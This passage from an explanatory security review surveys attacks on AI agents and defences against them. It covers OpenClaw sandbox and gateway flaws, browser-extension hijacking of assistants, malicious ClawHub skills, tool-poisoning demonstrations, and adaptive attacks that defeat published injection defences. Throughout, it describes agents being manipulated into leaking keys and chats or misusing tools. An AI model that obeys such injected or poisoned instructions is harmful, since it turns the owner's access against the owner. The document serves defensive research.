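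OpenClaw now describes its command approvals as guardrails for what the operator intends. They do not cover every way a program might load more code, and the project tells owners who need a strong boundary to use a sandbox or a separate machine.

### The gap between check and use

A sandbox's own checks can also fail. On 22 April, a week after the study period ended, researchers at the data security company Cyera reported four more flaws in OpenClaw. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* gives the most serious a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The sandbox software checked that a file's path lay inside the permitted folder, then wrote the file in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker who could already run code in the sandbox could replace the path with a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location. The software would then write the data outside the sandbox,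 which could let the attacker change settings or plant a program to run later.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because an attacker can change something after the software checks it but before the software uses it. Cyera found the same flaw in the code that reads files (7.7), where it could expose passwords and other private data from outside the sandbox.

The other two flaws had different causes. One (8.8) again came from judging a command by its text. A command that passed the check could contain the name of a stored secret, such as an access key, and the shell would replace the name with the secret when the command ran. The other (7.8) resembled the display-name mistake. When a local program connected to OpenClaw, the server verified its access token but relied on the program's own statement about whether it was acting for the owner.

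Cyera warns that an attacker with a single foothold inside the sandbox could use three of the four flaws to read secrets, gain the owner's rights and plant something for later use. That foothold could come from a malicious plugin or prompt injection. The fourth flaw, which leaks stored secrets through the shell, affects only owners who use the command allowlist.

The maintainers published fixes on 23 April, the day after the report. To fix the file flaws, the software now keeps hold of the file it has checked, so swapping the path has no effect. To prevent the false ownership claim, the server now issues separate tokens itself. The fix for the shell flaw makes allowlist mode less convenient, because OpenClaw now requires a review or explicit approval for every command that uses the shell feature involved, including harmless ones.

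### How moderate flaws combine

Suwansathit and colleagues also trace an attack that combines three flaws around the gateway, each rated only moderate or high on its own. A tool call could specify which gateway to contact, and the framework accepted any address and sent its access token there when it connected. An attacker who got the model to name his own server would receive the token and could use it to log in to the real gateway as an operator. The gateway then allowed him to rewrite the list of commands that run without approval, so he could run a command of his choice on the owner's computer.

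Each step depended on an assumption that seems reasonable by itself. The developers assumed that gateway addresses came from trusted code, and that anyone with permission to run commands could also be trusted to edit the rules for those commands. No check covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the command on the host.

OpenClaw's sandbox had a similar weakness. It isolates tools with Docker, a common program for running software in closed-off containers, but it used to rely entirely on Docker's defaults for isolation and pass container settings to Docker without checking them. Someone who could influence those settings could give the container control of Docker itself, and through it the whole machine. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6, which the study takes as a sign that the developers first built the sandbox to work and later added protection against attackers.

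Each layer applies its own trust rules, so fixing one can leave a path through the others. Suwansathit and colleagues propose a shared check of who started a request, what it is for and whether that party is allowed to make it, but they did not build or test this design.

### Control interfaces on the public internet

Attackers can sometimes take over an agent through a gateway that strangers can reach, without exploiting a bug. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, investigated four OpenClaw incidents and demonstrations for ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one, from 25 January, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet. Their settings files contained credentials for the owners' other applications. By typing requests into the chat window, the researcher also got the agent to use its skills and obtained full administrative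 rights inside its container.

A gateway that accepts connections only from its own computer is safer, but a web page can still reach it through the owner's browser, which runs on the same computer. In an attack that MITRE dates to 1 February, the owner only had to click a link. The linked page connected to the local gateway through the browser, turned off confirmation in the agent's settings, and ran commands outside the sandbox. The attack took milliseconds. MITRE concludes that the most dangerous attacks on such systems may be "high-level abuses of trust, configuration, and autonomy", and not low-level bugs alone.

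Estimates of how many OpenClaw installations can be reached from the public internet vary widely. Cyera reports that in May 2026 the search engine Shodan listed more than 65,000, while a similar service, ZoomEye, listed more than 180,000. An unknown share of these installations may still require a password.

On a regular installation, OpenClaw's gateway now accepts only local connections by default. OpenClaw's ready-made container images, however, accept outside connections, and the project tells owners to protect them with a login.

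### Clicks the user never made

Browser agents also have trust problems. In April 2026, researchers showed that other extensions could give any instruction to Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

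In July, the company Manifold Security published a way around part of this protection. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the flaw by inspecting the code. Claude for Chrome started one of the nine tasks when it registered a click on a certain element of Anthropic's website. Browsers record whether a click came from the user or from a script, but the extension did not check. Any other extension with permission to run scripts on that site could therefore fake the click.

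By default, the user still sees an approval box before Claude reads anything, and Manifold scored the flaw at 7.7 out of 10. If the user has chosen "Act without asking", the task runs immediately, and the score rises to 9.6. The Hacker News attributed the bug to the extension rather than the model, and the flaw was present whichever Claude model the user had selected.

Anthropic's limit of nine tasks reduced the danger, since attackers could no longer write their own instructions. But according to Manifold, one added line of code would have stopped the fake clicks, and Anthropic had not released a fix by 14 July, almost eight weeks after Manifold reported the problem. Anthropic had closed the report on the grounds that an earlier, still open report covered the same weakness. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts Manifold's finding among four attacks on AI agents that separate teams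 published within about ten days that July.

Other companies' AI assistants share the weakness found in Anthropic's. In September, the company Forever Security showed that one malicious extension could take over AI features in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude for Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, and the extension could insert its own code into that page. The extension needed only two common permissions, but the victim had to install it first. Comet, which Perplexity built around its AI agent, was the most exposed because a hijacked agent could read any file on the computer. The researchers had no evidence of real attacks.

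In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension could reach Claude's desktop agent through a logged-in web session, because the software treated the session as proof that the user had authorised a command. Anthropic is retiring the feature involved.

### What the count of 11 in 470 can show

Only 11 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories, about 2%, concern the context window. This share doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from prompt injection or how much effort developers should spend on it, mainly because it depends on what the project accepts as a vulnerability.

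OpenClaw's security policy already excluded reports of prompt injection alone in March 2026, in the middle of the study period. It also excluded exposure to the public internet, so the unprotected interfaces that MITRE described would not appear in the count either.

The injection flaws that became advisories were specific mistakes in the code. For example, OpenClaw copied the descriptions of Slack channels into the system message, so anyone who could edit a description could write text with the highest priority. It also stored messages from one agent to another under the user's label, so the model could not tell them from the owner's requests. Both flaws had a fix. For the second, the maintainers recorded where each message came from and marked it for the model. But if a model follows well-worded instructions in an invoice, the maintainers have no faulty line to correct. Even if they accepted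 this as a vulnerability, it might be a single entry in the list of advisories, however many hostile emails exploited it.

Sorting advisories by location also partly hides the role of prompt injection. The three-step gateway attack begins with a tool call that names the attacker's server, and prompt injection is an obvious way to get the model to make that call. A clearer case is *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. OpenClaw lets the model change some of the framework's settings but keeps a list of protected ones. The maintainers updated this list by hand, and it fell behind as they added settings. The mistake is in the list, but the entry describes the likely attacker as a "prompt-injected or otherwise compromised model". Manifold's browser flaw is just as hard to classify.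 The missing check is in ordinary code, but Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection because the fake click makes Claude follow a prompt that the user did not choose.

The larger numbers in the table also need careful interpretation. The messaging channels have 119 advisories partly because developers repeated the same mistakes in many of the 15 adapters. Such counts also miss some flaws. Of the five browser products that Forever Security attacked, only Chrome and Edge received an entry in the CVE catalogue. An advisory usually comes with a fix, so careful users have already closed most of the listed holes.

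Prompt injection looks more important in other kinds of sources. MITRE, which started from attacks rather than defects, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations. However, it examined only four cases, chosen because they had drawn attention. OpenClaw's documentation describes most of its failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

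Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, studied 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. They found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, mostly access control failures, sensitive data leaks, injection flaws and unsafe command execution. Some of these need no attacker. In one example, an agent asked to debug a project opens a settings file and repeats the passwords it finds there. The reports are unverified, and the researchers classified them using a standard catalogue of ordinary software weaknesses, which they acknowledge does not always capture indirect prompt injection well. The study therefore supports the view that conventional flaws are widespread, but it can't establish how much of the risk comes from injection.

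The 470 advisories show that a better model would not be enough to secure an agent. Even if the model were immune to prompt injection, a stranger using someone else's display name could still have given OpenClaw orders, and a web page could still have changed its settings through the gateway. Flawless code around the model would not be enough either, because the attacker in the invoice example could still steal the bookkeeper's old mail using only tool calls that the firm's rules permitted.

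## Skills, plugins and tool servers from third parties

Users often extend an agent with skills, plugins or MCP servers written by strangers. A skill, the simplest of these, is a folder containing a text file that explains in plain language how to do a task, such as editing slides or posting to a chat service. Some skills also contain scripts. A plugin adds code to the agent framework, and an MCP server is a separate program, on the user's machine or someone else's, that gives the agent tools. OpenClaw users get most of their skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 skills there on 22 June 2026, nearly twice as many as in March.

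### What an installation adds

An agent is supposed to follow the text of a skill. The framework puts that text in the context window as guidance on how to do the job, so the model has less basis for rejecting it than for rejecting a line in a stranger's email. By contrast, a payroll program that uses a third-party library runs the library's code but doesn't process its manual, so an instruction in the manual to send all salaries to one account would have no effect.

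The agent then follows the skill with the agent's own permissions. Snyk (2026), which sells security tools, notes that an OpenClaw skill can therefore use everything the agent can, including the agent's persistent memory. Any scripts in the skill run with the same permissions unless the owner has turned on a sandbox. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same skill can have different permissions on different machines, since the owner's settings determine what the agent may do. A reviewer who sees only the skill therefore can't tell how much damage it could cause.

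When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server also sends a description of each tool, which the framework shows to the model so that it can choose among them. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that a hostile server can use these descriptions to influence the model before anyone uses its tools. Inspecting every tool call does not prevent the model from reading this text.

### Malware in a package

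In late January 2026, the company Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, which then held 2,857 skills, and found that 341 were malicious (Koi, 2026). According to SC Media, 335 of them seemed to belong to a single campaign, which Koi called ClawHavoc. Many posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, and their instructions required the user to install another program first. On Windows, that program was a keylogger, which records what the victim types. On a Mac, the instructions fetched Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords and other private data.

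The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware took keys to cryptocurrency wallets and exchanges, passwords saved in browsers, and login credentials for other computers. Trend Micro examined two samples of the Mac program, which compressed the stolen files and uploaded them to the attackers' server. For unknown reasons, these samples did not collect a common type of settings file where programmers keep keys to AI services. Other samples may have stolen such keys, since *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) includes them in the campaign's stolen data.

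This trick also works on a person who follows the instructions by hand, but an agent with shell access can carry out the installation itself. Attackers wrote skills with that in mind. Of the 76 malicious skills Snyk confirmed in its own audit, 91% combined malicious code with prompt injection.

To publish on ClawHub, the attackers needed only a skill file and a GitHub account at least a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how they chose names close to those of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports a flaw in ClawHub that let anyone push a skill to the top of the rankings, so a high rank was weak evidence that a skill was safe.

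### Instructions in a tool description

A tool can be dangerous even if its code is harmless. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hostile instructions in a tool's description. The researchers gave Cursor, a programming agent, a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description told the model to read files containing private keys and pass their contents to the tool along with the numbers. Cursor did so. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval box didn't show the keys.

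A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that a poisoned tool can work even if the agent never uses it. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. The fact tool's description contained a false rule about how to send WhatsApp messages. When the agent next sent one, it followed this rule and sent the message to the researchers' number, together with the user's chat history, although the fact tool had never run.

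The agent again asked for approval. The approval box showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, and the user had to scroll sideways to see the rest of the message. Invariant Labs notes that sandboxing the hostile server would not help, because the server only has to supply a description.

Because a careful user might read the description before approving the server, the researchers made their server present a harmless description at first and switch to the hostile one the second time it started. Invariant Labs calls this switch a "rug pull". Some agent programs showed users the original description but did not tell them when it changed. An attacker could make the switch for only a few hours or only for certain users, which would make it hard to trace.

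In a second experiment, the researchers removed their server and sent the user a hostile WhatsApp message instead. This also worked, and the agent leaked the user's contacts, but the attack was somewhat harder and the researchers had to adapt the text. They suspect that models give less weight to a tool's output than to its description. If so, attackers would do better to put their text in a tool description than in an email, but one experiment is weak evidence for this.

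### How many skills are malicious

Estimates of the danger on ClawHub range from under 1% of skills to more than a third, largely because researchers counted different things.

| Study | Skills examined | Result | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious (12%) | Audit by a researcher working with his own OpenClaw agent |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 malicious (about 8%) | Continued scanning |
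| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh, another registry | 1,467 with any flaw (37%), 534 with a critical one (13%), 76 malicious (2%) | Automated detection; people confirmed the malicious skills |
| Xiong and Zhang, 22 June | 61,990 on ClawHub | 24,148 flagged by at least one of three scanners (39%), 446 by all three (0.7%) | Labels from ClawHub's scanners, mostly "suspicious" |

Snyk found at least one security flaw, of any severity, in 1,467 skills, though the title of its report calls them all "malicious payloads". Some contain an access key that the author forgot to remove. Others read web pages or social media posts, which Snyk counts as a weakness because an attacker could plant a prompt injection there. This group makes up 17.7% of ClawHub skills, and Snyk acknowledges that fetching outside content is often a skill's whole purpose. A user should delete a malicious skill,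 but one that is only vulnerable may just need a repair or tighter limits on the agent.

Even counts of malicious skills differ. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites an analysis by Antiy CERT, a security response team, that had found at least 1,184 by 5 February. Koi reported fewer eleven days later. Duplicates may explain part of the difference. Snyk, for example, counted a malicious skill again each time it appeared under a new name or author. Antiy traced its 1,184 skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, so the malicious share of the registry can change sharply when one account starts uploading or ClawHub bans it.

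Downloads are concentrated, so the share of skills that are malicious also differs from the chance of installing one. Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads. Snyk found no critical problems in 100 leading skills on skills.sh, but this is partly because it had tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms on popular legitimate skills.

### Infostealers and lookalike names in June 2026

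After the first reports, ClawHub began screening skills with its own scanner, ClawScan, and with VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs. In June, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described five malicious skills that this screening had not blocked.

Two of the five posed as assistants for TradingView, a financial charting website. One account published both on 17 May. They used the same fake installation step as the February campaign but delivered a different infostealer (a program that steals passwords and other data) from a new server. ClawHub's checks passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer and got past the scanners with a file too large for many of them to process. The company JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

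The remaining two skills made money by using the agent's ordinary abilities. One offered financial advice, but it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which the skill's operator could buy first at the lowest price. An antivirus program has little to detect in either skill, because the harm comes from the plan the agent follows. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. These five cases show that a malicious skill could pass the screening, but not how often this happened.

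ClawHub's documentation promised that only the owner of a name such as @openclaw could publish under it, but the registry did not always enforce this. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reports that Manifold Security checked 1,508 plugins and found 23 under @openclaw or @clawhub that belonged to unrelated accounts. All 23 could run code, but Manifold reviewed each one by hand and found nothing malicious.

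### Scanning and the cost of false alarms

An attacker can keep changing a text until it passes a skill scanner, as with the injection filter that EchoLeak got past. For *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits wrote four malicious skills and tested them on ClawHub's scanning system, a Cisco scanner and three scanners used by skills.sh. It got past all of these scanners. Three of the four skills took less than an hour to devise and build.

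One of the skills.sh scanners came from Snyk, which had reported in February that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills. The two results are compatible because Snyk based its detection rules on malicious skills it had already seen, while Trail of Bits wrote new skills to evade detection.

Legitimate skills can also look malicious. Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files include a script that loads compiled code into another program to work around a restriction in some sandboxes. Trail of Bits found it hard to imagine more suspicious behavior in a skill. Cisco's scanner rated it a low to medium risk, partly because its language model relied on the explanation in the skill's own text, though an attacker can also write a convincing explanation.

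Xiong and Zhang measured how often scanners missed skills that were a concern and how often they flagged acceptable ones. Without seeing the scanners' results, two reviewers decided which of 180 skills needed a closer look by a person, though such a concern does not prove malice. ClawHub's language-model scanner flagged 61% of the skills that concerned the reviewers, VirusTotal flagged 25%, and a conventional code scanner flagged 22%. Between a quarter and a half of each scanner's flags were on skills the reviewers would have let through. The reviewers also had concerns about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates may differ for the whole registry, because the sample came from just 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March.

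False alarms use up moderators' time. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw reports that its team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in one month. Around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automated system had wrongly marked as suspicious. The scanner's error rate can't be calculated from these figures, because OpenClaw doesn't give the total number of flags and some wrongly flagged authors probably never appeal. In June, the language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. Warnings on more than a third of the registry give users little help in choosing a skill, and moderators can't check every flagged skill by hand. Users also get few warnings from each other, since 78% of listings had no stars or comments.

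The ClawHub registry accepts only certain file types and rejects compiled programs and archives. Trail of Bits, which is otherwise highly critical of public registries, thinks this simple rule removes many possible attacks without seriously limiting what skills can do.

### Signatures, provenance and pinned versions

A registry can verify where a package came from instead of judging its contents. A digital signature lets users check who published the package and whether anyone has changed it since. This evidence of origin is called provenance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends that marketplaces use signed provenance, continuous monitoring and pinned versions.

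If ClawHub had tied its official names to OpenClaw's signing key, no other account could have published under them. But a criminal can still sign malware under a new name, so someone has to decide which publishers to trust. Trail of Bits therefore advises organizations to keep their own collections of approved skills and to treat public registries as untrusted code. This limits users to skills that someone has had time to review.

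Pinning keeps the agent on the exact version the user approved. Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text, and checking it before each use. Any change to a tool's description changes the hash, so this check would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. It would not have helped if the description had been hostile from the start. Pinning also delays useful updates, including security fixes, until someone approves them.

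A pinned skill can still change its behavior if it downloads instructions when it runs. Snyk found such downloads in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. The publisher of the financial-advice skill could similarly change what agents recommended without editing the skill itself.

### Keeping one tool's description away from another

Another kind of defence leaves a poisoned tool in place but stops its description from affecting how the agent uses other tools. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, which does this through isolated planning.

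Tool-Guard starts with all the tools in one group. When the model proposes a tool call, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps taken so far, and whether details such as a recipient or an account number come from the request or from earlier results. These checks happen before the call runs. Neither includes the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description can't influence them directly. If the call fails a check, Tool-Guard moves that tool into a second group. The model then plans the step again, once with each group's descriptions.

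In the WhatsApp example, the researchers' phone number would appear in neither the user's request nor any earlier result, so the call should fail. Tool-Guard would then move the WhatsApp tool into the second group, even though it isn't malicious. The model could still use the tool to send the message, but without the fact tool's false rule in its context.

Shi and colleagues tested the Tool-Guard defence on 97 AgentDojo tasks after poisoning about 40% of the tools, mostly ones the agent rarely used. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded on 10 tasks without the defence and on none with it. In repeated tests of three models, the average attack success rate with the defence was between 0.4% and 1.5%. The researchers also tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew how Tool-Guard worked and used software to refine the tool description. The best of these succeeded on 15 tasks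 without the defence and on 2 with it.

The two checks stop most of the attacks, and the separate groups mainly keep the agent useful. With only the checks, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o stayed at 2%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 72% to 56% when there was no attack and from 59% to 27% under attack.

Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long, with an average banking task taking 15 seconds instead of 4. Attacks could still disrupt the agent's work. With Tool-Guard on, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62% of tasks when there was no attack but only 38% under attack. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

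### Poisoning that lasts

*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examined how well tool poisoning works over longer tasks. In a 20-step task, simple poisoning soon lost most of its effect as the context window filled with other material. An agent might follow the hostile description early on but ignore it later. This suggests that tests with only a few steps can overstate the danger of simple attacks.

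The researchers then used an automated method to find wording whose influence lasts. In seven test scenarios with a small open model, simple poisoning failed completely in five, while one form of the new attack succeeded 75% of the time on average. Attacks prepared on small models also worked against much newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A language model that audited tool descriptions caught every example of five older attacks but none of the new one.

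Zhou and colleagues did not test Tool-Guard. It might do better than the auditor because it checks the proposed call rather than the description. But Shi and colleagues designed Tool-Guard mainly for attacks that misuse a legitimate tool, while the new attack leads the agent to call the attacker's own tool. The attack makes this call look like a sensible way to fix a problem in the task, so the call might pass a check of whether it fits the user's request.

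## Training models to resist injection, and measuring the result

Developers have tried to train models to respect role labels more reliably. They also use detectors, separate models that look for hostile text before the agent acts on it. Researchers test both defences by running attacks and counting how many succeed. The result depends heavily on who chose the attacks. Several defences that stopped nearly everything in their developers' tests failed almost completely when attackers tailored their methods to them.

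### The instruction hierarchy

In early 2024, a model might give a developer's instructions no more weight than a sentence on a web page. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared this to an operating system that runs even untrusted programs with full privileges. They proposed training the model to give system messages the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and finally tool output. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

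The model still has to follow many instructions from lower-priority sources. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, it should speak Spanish when a customer asks, because that fits the developer's purpose, but it should not obey an order to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues call the first kind of instruction aligned and the second misaligned, and they made training data for both.

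For aligned instructions, the researchers had a model write requests with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split each request into pieces. They put the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the target model to respond as it would to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the target model to answer as if it had not seen them, or to refuse if it could not proceed. To cover web browsing, they trained another model to write injections that fooled the target model, and added the injections to search results.

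This training improved GPT-3.5's defence against attempts to extract its system message by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The trained model also ignored or refused some harmless requests (over-refusal), which the researchers expected to fix with more data.

They assumed, for simplicity, that every instruction in a web page or tool output is misaligned. This works better for a search assistant than for the bookkeeper's invoice assistant. She may tell it to do whatever a colleague's email asks, which it can't do if it has learned to ignore every instruction in an email.

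Early results in products were disappointing. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tried common injection techniques on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, and found that the training did little to stop them. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison quotes Rehberger's conclusion that system instructions are "still not a security boundary."

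OpenAI has since improved the method. After further training, GPT-5 Mini's score for handling conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95, according to OpenAI. Its score rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on one test of over-refusal and fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on another. OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions", and the model's scores in science and mathematics held steady. But its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and its preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training may therefore have made its ordinary answers slightly worse.

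The hierarchy also relies on the framework to label each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model's training gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. Better training could therefore make labelling mistakes more harmful. OpenClaw, for example, used to store other agents' messages under the user's label. Attackers can also imitate a label. The same paper cites ChatInject, which forges the formatting of a more trusted role inside tool output.

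Real agents may need more levels than the original scheme provided. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level hierarchy and treats violations as more severe when they affect higher levels. More levels allow finer distinctions, but the framework then has to assign more labels correctly.

### Training against an attacker

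Another approach is to train a model on examples of attacks. If the examples are fixed in advance, the model may learn to resist only attacks like those. Meta SecAlign, a defence of this kind, had a reported attack success rate of 2% in a standard test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) searched for new attacks against it and reached 96%. They note that earlier research on image recognition had found that training made models robust only when the attacks kept improving during training, and then only against the types of attack included.

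OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a system in which the attacks keep improving. OpenAI trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to attack other models. It played against a varied group of defending models across many simulated scenarios, each specifying what the attacker could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked. The defenders earned one only if they both resisted the attack and completed the user's task, so they couldn't win by refusing to do anything.

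GPT-Red and the defenders improved together, because stronger defenders forced GPT-Red to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to produce injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, so that criminals cannot use it.

GPT-Red was also a strong attacker outside its training scenarios. In a copy of an earlier public contest, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI also tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

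The training helped most against attacks that GPT-Red had discovered. One family of attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's normal capabilities or make it more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

An attacker can still succeed with an attack GPT-Red never found. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the tests based on GPT-Red also limit the attacker to a single message. But someone attacking the bookkeeper's firm could send several related emails, such as an invoice and then a reminder that refers to it.

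### Detectors

A detector usually scans external text before the main model processes it and scores how likely the text is to contain an injection. If the score is too high, the framework withholds the text or returns a standard refusal. Developers like detectors because they can add one to any agent without retraining its model. Many detectors are small language models trained on harmless texts and known attacks.

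A detector can warn the model instead of blocking content. Claude Code checks files, web pages and other tool results, and adds a warning to the context window when it finds something that looks like an injection, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A false alarm then does less harm because the agent can still read the text, but the protection depends on how well the main model uses the warning.

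It is hard to distinguish injections from legitimate text. Many of the attacks that got past detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests resembled routine office text, such as a company policy that required deleting a file. Without context, a detector can't determine whether the policy is real. If the bookkeeper's firm set its detector to catch every such text, it would also block genuine invoices that ask the customer to update an address or use a new payment reference.

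### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers have tested many of these defences in AgentDojo, the simulated office environment used in several earlier experiments. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four environments with invented data, each with two sets of tasks. User tasks are ordinary requests, such as counting the day's appointments. Injection tasks are an attacker's goals, such as getting the agent to send a security code to the attacker's address. Each test case pairs one user task with one injection task from the same environment.

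| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants, cars) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as an email the agent has to read for the user's task. A program compares the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent created the appointment and whether it sent out the security code. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the results, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

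The benchmark yields three figures. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly and does nothing for the attacker. The *targeted attack success rate* is the share in which the attacker achieves his goal. If the invoice assistant wrote a perfect summary but also forwarded the old mail, the case would count as a success for the attacker and a failure on utility under attack. If the hostile email only confused the assistant into giving up, utility under attack would fall but the attacker's success rate would stay the same.

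A low attack success rate means little without the other two figures, because an agent that can't send email will also fail when an attacker tells it to send one. In the first results, from 2024, the more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weak models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Every model completed less than 66% of the tasks even when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a detector cut this to 8%.

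Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add new attacks, since it is easy to build a defence against any particular one. Many later researchers still tested their defences only on existing attacks.

The location of the hostile text also affects the result. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo tasks on 13 models and put the same hostile text either in a tool's output or in its description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer in one location was more vulnerable in the other. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash was 8.8% with the text in the output and 74.6% with it in the description. For GPT-4.1, it was 54.9% in the output and 6.8% in the description.

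These results only partly support the suspicion, raised by Invariant Labs' WhatsApp experiment, that models are more likely to follow instructions in tool descriptions than in tool output. Most models in the study had similar or lower rates when the text was in the description. The median model's risk was only 1.4 percentage points higher than a test of tool output alone would show, but for a few models such a test would be badly misleading.

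### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks tuned to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly writes a hostile text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write a better text. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful texts, and the program keeps the best of the new ones. In another, the attacking model learns from the scores. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

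| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source and tells the model which to follow | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO (against jailbreaks) | Adds a protective text found by automated search | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Every case tested |
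| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | Trains the model on harmful requests | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect hostile text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the method |

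The gap was largest for the defences that had seemed strongest. With AgentDojo's built-in attacks, success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1%. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request to keep the model on task, but an attack can succeed by presenting the hostile action as a necessary first step in that task. MELON relies on an injected instruction producing the same action with or without the user's request, so an attacker can defeat it with an instruction that works only when the request is present.

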